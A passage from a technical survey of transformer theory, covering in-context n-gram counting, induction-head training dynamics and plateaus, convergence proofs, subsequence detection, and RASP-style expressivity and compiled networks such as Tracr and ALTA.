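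The main difficulty is that attention returns averages, so one match out of one looks the same as 100 out of 100, although the second is far better evidence. Zhou and colleagues recover the counts by multiplying averages. For example, if 20% of the tokens in a 1,000-token text are *b*, 30% of those follow an *a*, and 50% of the resulting *ab* pairs are followed by *c*, then *abc* occurs 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30 times. Attention can supply each of these fractions, and a wide enough MLP can multiply them to any required accuracy.

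The researchers then trained standard transformers on sequences from 20,000 random trees with three symbols and a maximum order of up to 5, and tested them on new trees. No method can do better on average than context-tree weighting under the prior it assumes. Even two-layer transformers came close to its performance, and extra layers made little difference, although the construction would need seven layers at depth 5. The transformers also did better than fixed-order Kneser-Ney smoothing, which subtracts a fixed amount from every count and gives the freed probability to shorter contexts. Attention-only models performed poorly.

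To find out why two layers are enough, Zhou and colleagues built the attention steps by hand and trained only the last MLP and the output layer. When given the counts, this hybrid did about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer. Without them, it did slightly worse. This suggests that the MLP learns a good approximation to the weights directly from the counts, instead of computing them one context length at a time.

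Transformers trained and tested on sources where some symbols could never follow certain contexts clearly beat context-tree weighting, whose built-in assumptions were wrong for these sources. The transformers had learned the right assumptions from the training data.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a related result for a transformer trained on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 chains. The transformer identified the order of each sequence and used the counts of that order. Always using order-3 counts would also be correct in the long run, but they are much noisier when the sequence is order 1. Soft matching alone can't easily explain this behaviour, because the number of matches is weak evidence of which order predicts better.

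Two layers are not always enough to find the structure in a source. In one experiment in *Learning Source Structure*, each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of hidden symbols, and the two symbols follow separate Markov chains. The assignment of pairs to tokens changes with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer models' losses were 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the true source. This gap was 0.124 for a method that ignored the pairs, 0.040 for eight-layer models with more training, and 0.038 for the best possible method.

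A low average loss doesn't prove that a model uses the optimal method, so the researchers also tested what happens when that method's assumptions are wrong. They trained transformers on a version with 64 tokens and a fixed assignment of pairs, then tested them with the tokens shuffled. The optimal method for the training data would still fit two separate chains and, on one set of sources, lose 2.30 bits per token even after 1,024 tokens. The two-layer transformer lost 2.31. Matching the method's error this closely is better evidence that the model learned the same assumptions than matching it on familiar data would be, but it doesn't identify the circuit that applies them.

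## How training reaches these solutions, and where it stalls

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight's step is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the gradient is the list of these slopes. Where the gradient is close to zero, training almost stops, even if far better weights exist. Small transformers that learn in-context counting spend much of their training on plateaus, where the loss barely changes, and then improve suddenly.

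### From single tokens to pairs

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studies two-layer, attention-only transformers trained on order-1 Markov chains with two or three tokens, using a new random chain for each sequence. The models first gave every token the same probability. They soon learned order-0 counting, which predicts each token from how often it has occurred in the sequence so far. The loss then barely improved for a long time before dropping quickly to nearly the best possible value as the models switched to counting token pairs.

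To identify these stages, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of each strategy throughout training. During the plateau, the predictions were closest to order-0 counting. At the second drop, they moved towards order-1 counting, and the attention maps came to match the two-layer induction circuit. One-layer models never had the second drop. A model with three heads per layer, trained on order-2 chains, went through four stages: uniform guessing, then counting of orders 0, 1 and 2.

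Order-0 counting may slow training down, even though it looks like a step towards counting pairs. Models trained on chains where order-0 counting is no better than guessing learned to count pairs much sooner, even when tested on the original chains. This evidence is only suggestive, because the change of data may also have made the pairs easier to learn.

A simplified model helps to explain the order of events. It has no softmax. Its first layer has one weight for each distance back in the text, and its second layer has a matrix that scores how well any two tokens match. All the weights in each layer start out equal. For chains with two tokens, the researchers calculated what the first steps of gradient descent do:

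- In the first step, the second layer's scores for identical tokens grow about four times as much as its scores for different tokens, so it starts to compare tokens correctly. The first layer gets no useful signal. Its strongest push is towards the current token, and the push fades smoothly with distance.
- In the second step, the second layer can already compare tokens, and the first layer's weight on the previous token becomes the largest.

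If the second layer learns slowly, the first layer favours the current token and the second treats all tokens alike, which amounts to order-0 counting. Two steps are provably enough to reach order-1 counting if the learning rates and weight decay are suitable and the second step uses more informative chains than the first.

The calculation also predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour all odd distances, although only a distance of 1 is useful. Real transformers showed this pattern shortly before the second drop. It arises because the token three steps back is a fairly good substitute for the previous one. These two tokens are two steps apart, and a two-token chain is likely to return to the same token after two steps, whether it tends to repeat or to alternate. The token two steps back is one step from the previous token, so the two usually match in chains that tend to repeat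 and differ in chains that tend to alternate, and these effects cancel out on average.

### A flat region for every shorter context

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus by looking at the gradient itself. If *p*_θ(*s*) is the model's probability for token *s* and *p*(*s*) is the true one, the slope of the loss *L* with respect to a weight θ is

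$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \big(p_\theta(s) - p(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where the average is over all chains and sequences. Each term multiplies the model's error by the effect of the weight on the prediction.

Suppose that, in an order-2 chain, *a* has probability 0.9 after *ab* and 0.3 after *bb*, and that the two contexts are equally common. A perfect order-1 predictor uses only the *b* and gives *a* probability 0.6, which is 0.3 too low after *ab* and 0.3 too high after *bb*. The slope of the loss with respect to this prediction is −1.25 in the first context and +1.25 in the second. A weight that changes the prediction in the same way after every *b* therefore has a total slope of zero. Only weights that affect the two contexts differently receive a training signal.

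Varre and colleagues then construct weights for which no such signal exists. They start from the version of in-context counting with one first-layer head per token, where head *h* copies the token *h* steps back. To count at a lower order, they set to zero the value matrices of the heads for the older tokens and the parts of the second layer that would process those heads' outputs.

To use an older token, a head has to write it and the second layer has to read it. Changing only one of them has no effect on the attention scores, because either nothing reads the head's output or the second layer reads zeros, so the slope in either direction alone is zero. Changing both by 0.01 changes the scores by at most on the order of 0.01 × 0.01.

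The heads that are still on don't provide a signal either. Their attention is almost hard, and the slope of a softmax weight is proportional to the weight, so the slope is close to zero at positions that get almost no attention. Training could still shift the second layer's attention among the exact matches, but the resulting change in the prediction depends only on the chain and the short context, and the errors cancel as in the example.

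The theorem bounds the size of the gradient by two terms. One is √*c* times the mean squared error of the counts, and the other is proportional to *T*√*c* e^−*c*, where *c* is the scale of the weights and *T* is the length of the sequence. The squared error of an observed frequency normally falls only as 1/*T*, although Varre and colleagues describe the counting error as falling exponentially with length. Even at the slower rate, both terms go to zero if, for example, *c* grows in proportion to *T*. Because the gradient vanishes only in this limit, Varre and colleagues call these sets of weights *near-stationary points*.

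A near-stationary point can slow training, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training will come near it or how long it will stay there. Varre and colleagues suggest that models escape through the curvature of the loss or the random noise in training. In the experiment on chains where order-0 counting is useless, the models did not stay on a plateau for long, even though those chains also have a near-stationary point at order 0, where the model guesses uniformly.

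### The plateaus in the 4-gram experiment

Varre and colleagues trained a transformer on in-context 4-grams, which are Markov chains of order 3. The test loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the losses of exact order-0, order-1 and order-2 counting, before it reached the loss of order-3 counting.

A simplified model with two heads in its first layer was trained on order-2 chains with a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of length 32. At first, both heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. On the next plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous token. Then one head switched to the token two steps back, and the loss dropped again. General attention-only transformers behaved the same way.

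The attention maps make it much more likely that the model was counting pairs on that plateau, which a matching loss alone would not prove. The second head duplicated the first, whereas the main construction switches it off, but Varre and colleagues note that the result also covers duplicate heads.

The theory does not explain why both heads attend to the previous token first. In these chains, the token two steps back is just as important on average, and under some further assumptions, a model that matches only that token is also at a near-stationary point. It is also unclear what the models compute on short sequences, where exact counts are unreliable. The smoothing experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues partly answer this for fully trained models, but not for models on a plateau.

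### How the first layer finds the previous token

Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent can find the whole order-1 circuit. They train only two blocks of weights in a disentangled transformer. The block in the first layer scores each pair of positions, and the block in the second layer compares tokens. They train the blocks one at a time, starting with the first layer.

While the first layer trains, the push on the score that position *i* gives to position *j* is proportional to the following quantity (leaving out small errors and the effect of the softmax):

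$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\, P(x_j = s,\, x_i = s')\right] - 1$$

Here π(*s*′ | *s*) is the probability that *s*′ follows *s* in a given chain, μ(*s*′) is how common *s*′ is overall, and the average is over chains. For the previous position, *g* equals the *χ² mutual information* between a token and the one before it, a measure of dependence that is zero if the two are independent. Each further step along a chain can only lose information, and Nichani and colleagues use this to prove that no other position gets as strong a push.

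We can calculate *g* for chains with a two-token vocabulary, where each chain repeats its last token with probability *q* and *q* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At distance *r*, *g* is the average of (2*q* − 1)^(*r*+1). This gives 1/3 for the previous token and 0, 1/5, 0 and 1/7 for the next four distances. So *g* is largest for the previous token, and the weaker push towards odd distances appears here too.

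In the second stage, the scale of the token comparison grows until it is proportional to log *T*. The final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most about log *T* / *T*^(*c*γ), where *c* is a constant and γ is larger when no transition is very unlikely. The trained model also works on chains unlike those in training, as long as they have no near-impossible transitions.

The proof assumes that the position scores start at zero and that the second layer starts with a slight preference for matching tokens. Without that preference, the first layer would get no useful signal, as in the first step of the simplified model above. The proof also assumes that all tokens are alike on average across the random chains.

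*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a similar result, with the same rate, for a model closer to a standard transformer. Training again has two stages, and it changes only one score for each distance back and a single multiplier in the second layer. The proof assumes the MLP already produces the right output. This assumption is mild at order 1, because the MLP only has to pass on the current token, which the residual connection already supplies. At higher orders, the MLP has to remove the oldest token from the packed context, and the proof does not show that training can find weights that do this.

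### Which head takes which token

If several heads start out identical, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so they can never divide the tokens among themselves. In experiments, Nichani and colleagues saw the heads specialize, but they left the proof for future work.

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for higher orders by giving each head its own starting position. Their network has one head for each position in a window, an MLP that selects which copied tokens to use, and a second attention layer that looks for matches. They train the MLP first, then the first attention layer, and finally the multiplier in the second attention layer.

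The trained MLP selects the set of positions that maximizes a modified χ² mutual information, which multiplies the information in each context by the probability of that context. Longer contexts are rarer, so they count for less, and the MLP doesn't always select every token that matters. If an older token has only a small effect on the next one, the model may ignore it, which gives it more matches. The proof covers chains of any order, but the trained model doesn't always do exact counting of that order.

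With three heads, Chen and colleagues' theorem requires each head to put at least 98.8% of its attention on its own position before training begins. This is a much stronger condition than the slight break in symmetry between the heads that they describe. The proof therefore shows that training can sharpen existing specialization among the heads, but not that it can create it. Chen and colleagues report similar convergence in experiments that train all the weights together. Varre and colleagues point out that the staged training and the starting point also remove the plateaus they wanted to explain.

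### How long the plateau lasts

Two further results give the time an induction head takes to appear. *How Transformers Get Rich* studies a model trained to produce two outputs. The first copies the token two places before the last, a fixed rule that a 4-gram model can represent, and the second is the output of an induction head. The tokens are drawn from a normal distribution, and the loss is the squared error. The model has six trainable parameters, all starting at the same small positive value.

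Training first adjusts the first layer until every position holds the previous token. The second layer then quickly learns most of the 4-gram rule, plateaus, suddenly learns the induction head, and converges.

The two parts learn at different speeds because of how attention computes its scores. The 4-gram rule depends on a positional weight, whose gradient is large from the start. The induction head depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly while they are small. Their growth is exponential, so going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about as long as going from 0.1 to 1. Only the later growth visibly reduces the loss, so the improvement looks sudden even though the weights have been growing all along.

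The plateau's length is proportional to *L* log(1/σ), where *L* is the text length and σ is the starting value of the weights. Starting at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles the plateau's length. The factor *L* arises because the induction head's share of the initial loss shrinks as the text gets longer.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) train all the layers together on a different task. The prompt lists *N* items, each followed by its label, and ends by repeating one of the items, whose label the model must output. Each item and each label is a vector of *D* numbers. The simplified transformer has 28*D*² weights, or about 115,000 for *D* = 64, but they prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights.

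The proof relies on symmetry. If rotating all the items doesn't change how likely they are, the average gradient also stays the same under rotation. This leaves each block of weights with only one or two numbers that can change. The argument requires all weights to start at zero and uses the exact average gradient over all possible data. It resembles D'Angelo and colleagues' symmetry argument for renaming tokens.

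In experiments, only 3 of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to its item, another matches the final item to the stored items, and the third outputs the matching item's label. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero, the induction head emerged slightly faster.

They then prove how long these three numbers take to reach 1/2, assuming that only these three can change, that all the vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the model always has to recall the last pair:

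1. The output weight emerges first, in a time proportional to *N*. Even untrained attention returns an average that includes the correct label, so it helps to output some of that average.
2. The matching weight in the second layer is next, in a time proportional to *N*². The untrained first layer gives each label only a diluted copy of its item, so the signal is weaker by another factor of *N*.
3. The first layer is last, also in a time proportional to *N*². Once the other two are in place, it gets a strong signal and learns quickly.

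Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the wait about four times as long. In *How Transformers Get Rich*, the wait grows only linearly with length, probably because the first layer is already fully trained when timing begins. The tasks and losses also differ, so neither rate is a general law for transformers.

In Muşat and colleagues' model, the second layer begins to learn before the first, as in the simplified model of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. In several of the other proofs, the first layer is trained first, which is possible because the second layer's starting weights already favour matching tokens.

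### Existence at every order, convergence in special cases

Two layers can represent in-context counting of any order. The proofs that training finds such a circuit cover much less:

| Result | Task | What training changes | Schedule | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* | Order 1, two tokens | Distance weights and a token matrix | Two steps, with special data in the second | Equal weights within each layer |
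| Nichani and colleagues | Order 1 | Position scores and a token matrix | Layer 1, then layer 2 | Layer 2 slightly favours matches |
| Chen and colleagues | Any order, but may match fewer tokens | MLP, distance scores and one multiplier | MLP, then layer 1, then layer 2 | Each head almost entirely on its own position |
| *How Transformers Get Rich* | A 4-gram rule plus an induction head | Six numbers | Layer 1, then layer 2 | Small, equal, positive weights |
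| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | Order 1 | Distance scores and one multiplier | Layer 1, then layer 2 | MLP already optimal |
| Muşat and colleagues | Recalling a label | Three numbers | All together | Zero |

None of these proofs covers ordinary training of a standard transformer, in which all the weights start at small random values and change together. In practice, such training does find good solutions at low orders, so what is missing there is mainly theory. At higher orders, it is unclear whether training fails because the required weights are hard to reach or only because it stops too early. A plateau can easily be mistaken for a limit, as with the single-head models that first seemed able only to count pairs but learned order 4 with longer training.

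*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) suggests that deeper models add a further complication, because several circuits can compete during training. The paper follows a three-layer model with one head per layer as it learns order-1 counting from 12 random starts, and tracks the strength of seven components to see which of three induction circuits wins. A convergence proof for such a model would have to predict which circuit training finds, as well as show that it finds one.

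## Detecting subsequences, and writing transformers as programs

An order-*k* induction head compares tokens at fixed distances from the current position, and soft matching allows gaps only at those distances. Some patterns, such as subsequences, don't fix these distances. A *subsequence* keeps its symbols in order but may have gaps of any length between them, whereas a *substring* is contiguous. For example, *bacbbc* contains *abc* as a subsequence (at positions 2, 4 and 6) but not as a substring.

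To find the substring, a network can copy the previous two tokens to every position and compare them with the pattern. This doesn't work for the subsequence, because the *b* can be any distance after the *a*. A detector for *a…b…c* instead tracks how much of the pattern has occurred so far.

### One layer for each symbol

Layer 1 marks every position by which an *a* has occurred. Layer 2 looks for a *b* at a position that layer 1 has marked, and marks that position and all later ones. Layer 3 does the same for *c*, using the marks from layer 2. If σ_ℓ is the ℓ-th symbol of the pattern and *M*₀ is 1 everywhere, the marks are

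$$M_\ell(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_j = \sigma_\ell \text{ and } M_{\ell-1}(j) = 1 \text{ for some } j \le i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On *bacbbc*, they look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | *b* | *a* | *c* | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| Layer 1: *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2: *a…b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 3: *a…b…c* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

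The *b* at position 1 and the *c* at position 3 come too early, so they have no effect. The mark at the last position is the answer for the whole string.

Each layer needs only one head, and an MLP combines the token with the latest mark into a single number for the next head to detect. The construction needs no positional encodings because the causal mask hides everything after the current position.

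### Patterns that repeat a symbol

The standard causal mask lets each position attend to itself. This is harmless for *a…b…c*, since no token is both an *a* and a *b*. But for *a…a*, layer 2 looks for an *a* at a position that layer 1 marked, and layer 1 marks even the first *a*. The network therefore counts the same *a* twice and accepts a string like *bac*.

A strict mask, which also hides the current position, solves this problem. The first *a* has no mark, because no *a* came before it. All marks now appear one position late, so the final MLP also has to check whether the last token completes the pattern.

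*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves that this limitation applies to all transformers with hard attention, no positional encodings, and masks that include the current position. They can't recognize any set of strings where doubling a letter can change whether a string belongs to the set, so they must treat *a* and *aa* alike.

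Soft attention can also solve this by counting. To detect *a…a*, the network checks whether at least two *a*'s have occurred, which takes one layer instead of two. For *b…a…a*, it counts the *a*'s that come after a *b*. The general subsequence program in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the inclusive mask and requires only one match at each step, so for *a…a* it would accept a single *a*. Requiring at least two *a*'s corrects this.

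### A signal that shrinks with length

If a soft-attention head gives every visible position the same score, and the value is 1 at each *a* and 0 elsewhere, then its output at position *i* is the number of *a*'s so far divided by *i*. On *bacbbc*, this gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. The output is at least 1/*i* if there has been an *a* so far and exactly 0 otherwise, so at position 1,000 the MLP may have to distinguish 0.001 from 0.

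The *Cookbook* gives an MLP that divides its input by a tolerance ε and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The output is exactly 0 if the input is 0, and exactly 1 if the input is at least ε. With ε = 1/*N*, the MLP works for texts of up to *N* tokens, but its weights grow in proportion to *N*.

A second version computes the tolerance from the input, using the value 1/(*i* + 1) that a head can get from the BOS token. Its weights work at every length, but each mark has the value 1/(*i* + 1) instead of 1. If the next layer averages these small marks, a single mark near the end of the text contributes only about 1/*i*². After three layers, the signal at position 1,000 can be as small as one billionth.

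The network therefore has to amplify the signal between layers. Huang and colleagues let their MLPs use a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, and layer normalization can also enlarge tiny differences. Attention can amplify the signal by itself if matching positions score higher than others. The average is still exactly 0 when nothing matches, but if one position in 1,000 matches and its score is 11.5 higher than the rest, the average rises to 0.99, as in the earlier softmax calculation.

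### The detector in RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced a small programming language called RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable is a sequence with one value for each position. Operations on the values at a single position correspond to MLPs. An attention head corresponds to a pair of operations: `select` chooses which positions each position attends to, and `aggregate` averages a variable over them. The detector takes four lines:

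```
prevs    = select(indices, indices, <=);
seen_a   = aggregate(prevs, indicator(tokens=="a")) > 0;
seen_ab  = aggregate(prevs, indicator(tokens=="b" and seen_a)) > 0;
seen_abc = aggregate(prevs, indicator(tokens=="c" and seen_ab)) > 0;
```

The first line defines the causal mask, which has to be explicit because RASP describes transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input. The other lines compute the three rows of marks. Each `aggregate` becomes a head in a later layer than everything it depends on, so this program needs three layers with one head each.

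However, RASP leaves out some of the difficulty of building a real network. It allows any function at a single position, so the test `> 0` is exact no matter how small the average is. It also doesn't specify the width or precision the network would need.

Weiss and colleagues tested whether these sizes are enough in practice. They wrote programs for eight tasks, such as reversing a string, and trained transformers with the number of layers and heads that each program required. The best of four training runs exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and reached 96% on the other. With one layer fewer, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% on reversal, but only from 99.8% to 99.0% on sorting. The one-layer sorting models appeared to count how often each token occurred and rebuild the sorted list from the counts, which is possible with a small alphabet. A RASP program therefore gives only an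 upper limit on the size a task needs, because a smaller solution may exist.

### What hard attention and counting can recognize

In formal language theory, a *language* is any set of strings, such as all strings that contain *a…b…c*. Two classes are useful here:

- A language is *piecewise testable* if we can define it by combining subsequence tests with "and", "or" and "not". An example is "contains *a…b* but not *b…a*".
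- A language is *star-free* if we can build it from single symbols and the empty string using union, concatenation and complement (everything not in a given set), without an operation for unlimited repetition.

Every piecewise testable language is star-free. Some languages that seem to need repetition are also star-free, such as the one containing the empty string, *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on. It consists of exactly the strings of *a*'s and *b*'s that don't start with *b*, don't end with *a*, and don't contain *aa* or *bb*. The language of all strings with an even number of *a*'s and no other letters is not star-free.

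The property "contains the substring *bb*" is star-free but not piecewise testable. The string *ab* repeated *k* times contains every pattern of up to *k* symbols as a subsequence, because each *ab* can supply whichever symbol comes next. Adding a *b* at the end keeps all of these subsequences but creates the substring *bb*. No combination of tests for subsequences of up to *k* symbols can therefore distinguish the two strings, and this holds for every *k*.

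Two restricted forms of RASP connect these classes to transformers. In B-RASP, all values are true or false, and each attention operation reads from the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition. Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that B-RASP programs are equivalent to transformers with hard attention, strict masks and no positional encodings, and that both recognize exactly the star-free languages. The counter-free automata discussed with n-gram models recognize the same languages.

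C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, models soft attention instead. Its only way to combine positions is to count how many positions so far meet a condition, and it can then add, subtract and compare counts. Huang and colleagues add two kinds of position information: fixed offsets, such as "the previous token", and periodic ones, such as "an even position". The table compares what the programs can recognize:

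| Language | Piecewise testable | Star-free (B-RASP) | C-RASP | C-RASP with positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains *a…b…c* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contains *bb* as a substring | no | yes | no | yes |
| Last symbol other than *e* is *b* | no | yes | no | no |
| Only *a*'s, an even number of them | no | no | no | yes |
| At least as many 1s as 0s | no | no | yes | yes |
| Even number of *a*'s among other symbols | no | no | no | no |

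All of these models can detect subsequences. Detecting substrings in C-RASP generally requires position information, except for *ab* when the alphabet has only two letters. Any string with an *a* somewhere before a *b* must then switch from *a* to *b* at some point, so the substring *ab* and the subsequence *a…b* occur in the same strings.

The third row of the table is a problem for soft attention because the network has to find the most recent symbol that isn't *e*, and counting doesn't reveal which symbol came last. Hard attention that breaks ties to the right finds it in one step.

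Huang and colleagues tested whether C-RASP predicts what trained transformers do. They trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 languages that finite automata can recognize, then tested them on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. They had found C-RASP programs with positions for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The models generalized to the longer strings on the 13 and failed on the four, which included the language in the third row. This is strong evidence that C-RASP is a better predictor of length generalization than the size of the automaton or whether the language is star-free.

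Huang and colleagues also prove that a learner will generalize on these programs, but only if the learner is idealized. This learner chooses a transformer that perfectly fits all strings up to half the maximum length and is nearly the simplest one that does, by a measure they define. The proof doesn't cover gradient descent or training on a limited sample of strings.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives a related guarantee for fixed-precision transformers, which can recognize all piecewise testable languages. Under the paper's assumptions, two of these networks that agree on every string up to a certain length agree on all strings. With *L* layers in the deeper network, an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, and a constant *r* that depends on the number format, a sufficient length is

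$$\binom{rL + |\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|}$$

With three symbols and *rL* = 30, the bound is a length of 5,456. Nobody could check every string of that length, but the bound means that a finite amount of data determines how the network behaves on all longer inputs.

### How many layers a pattern needs

The detector uses one layer for each symbol, and some patterns can't be detected with fewer. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that a C-RASP program with counts nested *k* deep is equivalent to a transformer with *k* layers. These transformers have no positional encodings and round all numbers to a fixed precision except inside attention.

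The paper then considers strings made of *k* alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s, starting with *a*, such as *aabbba* for *k* = 3. For *k* ≥ 2, a transformer needs exactly *k* layers to recognize these strings. It therefore needs at least *k* layers to detect an alternating subsequence of *k* symbols. A string has the block form exactly when it contains the *k*-symbol alternating subsequence that starts with *a* but not the one that starts with *b*. If *k* − 1 layers were enough to detect one of these subsequences, they would also be enough for the other, because we can swap the letters. A transformer could then run both detectors in parallel and recognize the block form with only *k* − 1 layers, which is too few.

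The proof starts from the fact that a program with one level of counting can detect how many *a*'s and *b*'s there are, and what the last symbol is, but not their order. In a deeper program, the innermost comparisons might be conditions such as "there are more *a*'s than *b*'s so far". In a long enough string, we can fix the beginning and end so that each of these comparisons either stays true or stays false throughout the middle. We can then replace them with constants, which removes one level of counting.

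Repeating this eventually leaves one level, with some of the middle still free. Suppose the fixed beginning ends in *b* and the fixed end consists of *a*'s. Then a middle of *bbaa* adds no blocks, but *aabb* adds two. The letter counts are the same, so the program gives both strings the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

Other patterns can need fewer layers. Counting detects *a…a…a* in one layer. Without a causal mask, a head can attend in both directions, so two layers are enough for *a…b…c*. The first checks whether each *b* has an *a* before it and a *c* after it, and the second checks whether any *b* meets both conditions. In general, *k* + 1 layers without the mask can detect patterns of 2*k* + 1 symbols. Two levels of counting can also check whether brackets of a single type balance, however deeply they are nested. The program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets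 up to each position, then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin show that hard-attention transformers also have a depth hierarchy, in which every additional layer lets them recognize new languages. They show this with strings that contain *k* *a*'s in a row once we delete all the *c*'s.

To test the theory for soft attention, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang trained transformers with 1 to 10 layers on the alternating blocks, without positional encodings. At each position, the model had to predict which symbols could come next. This is slightly easier than recognition because the model sees only valid strings, and the theory predicts that *k* blocks need *k* − 2 layers. Training strings had 201 to 250 symbols, and test strings had up to 400. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right:

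| Blocks | Layers predicted | Accuracy with that many layers | Accuracy with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 51% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 37% |
| 7 | 5 | 100% | 49% |
| 8 | 6 | 95% | 75% |
| 9 | 7 | 95% | 66% |
| 10 | 8 | 96% | 77% |
| 11 | 9 | 96% | 31% |
| 12 | 10 | 62% | 27% |

The match is close but imperfect. Models with one layer too few can still get many strings right, because the theorem only rules out a network that works on all strings of every length. The 10-layer model's 62% on 12 blocks probably reflects the difficulty of training, since suitable weights exist. The theory also predicts a depth hierarchy for common positional encodings, but the researchers didn't test this because they expected the hierarchy to appear only on extremely long inputs.

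### The width of a compiled program

The standard translation of a C-RASP program also needs a width of about twice the number of variables, according to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026). The detector for *a…b…c* has about a dozen variables, so a few dozen coordinates are enough.

Lookups require much larger C-RASP programs. An attention head can compare any query with any key, but a C-RASP program can only count positions that meet a condition fixed in advance, so it needs separate counts for different possible queries. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that on one retrieval task, the number of counts must grow exponentially, and so does the width of the compiled transformer. C-RASP versions of the induction head have the same weakness, since they keep a separate count for every pair of tokens. A large C-RASP program is therefore poor evidence that a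 transformer needs to be large.

### Turning programs into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that automates the last step of a construction by turning RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. The compiler first works out which operations depend on each other and which values each variable can take. It then builds an MLP or an attention head for each operation, assigns these to layers, and gives every variable its own coordinates.

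One of their examples computes the fraction of tokens so far that are *x*, which is the same calculation as the first step of the subsequence detector. The compiled network has 14 coordinates, 12 of them for the input.

Researchers mainly use these networks to test interpretability methods, which are meant to explain how a trained network produces its outputs. They normally don't know the correct explanation, but with a compiled network they can check the method's result against the program. Lindner and colleagues report that another group used Tracr to evaluate a method for finding circuits automatically. They recommend treating such tests as a minimum standard, since a method that works on compiled networks may still fail on trained ones.

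Compiled networks differ from trained ones in several ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr's networks use only hard attention, often have more layers than they need, and have much larger embeddings than trained models. Tracr also leaves out layer normalization.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that squeezed all the variables into fewer coordinates. The network that computes the fraction of *x*'s worked just as well with 6 coordinates as with 14. A compressed network for sorting also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original network's was only about 0.8. The original stored each token's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed network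 seemed to store it as a single number. So even when training starts from a known program and can change very little, the trained network may not follow that program exactly.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that also allow loops, by using the same weights in every layer. One program computes whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. Each position combines its own bit with its left neighbour's result once that result is ready, so *N* bits take *N* − 1 layers. A similar loop could detect subsequences by passing along how many symbols of the pattern have occurred, but it would need about as many layers as the text has tokens, instead of one for each symbol in the pattern.

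ALTA also needs smaller MLPs than Tracr. Tracr handles several variables by building a table with an entry for every combination of their values, whereas ALTA stores only the rules the program uses. To check whether five letters form one of 10,000 words, a full table needs 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) entries, but a list of rules needs only about 10,000.

Shaw and colleagues use compiled programs to study why training can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. They train a network to reproduce the program's intermediate values as well as its final answers. Sometimes this is enough for the network to learn the program. In other cases the network still fails, which suggests that some part of the architecture, such as the type of positional encoding, is limiting it.

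The training data can also be the problem. Shaw and colleagues prove that if removing part of a program would not change any answer on the training set, the data don't determine all of the compiled network's weights, even when training includes the intermediate values. For example, if every training string with an *a*, a *b* and a *c* contains them in that order, a network that checks only whether all three letters are present fits the data as well as the real detector does.

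*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes short RASP programs as easy for transformers to represent, and introduces RASP-L, a restricted version for models with a causal mask. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) says that a small transformer might find a short program by chance, but predicts that large ones will start out mixing many computations chaotically. A program's short length is therefore weak evidence that training will find it.

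## Copying a long string by looking up n-grams

A network can copy a string by repeating an induction step. Each step finds the place in the original that matches the end of the copy so far, then outputs the token that came next. Matching one token is enough if no token occurs twice. Otherwise the network has to match several tokens at once, as an order-*k* induction head does.

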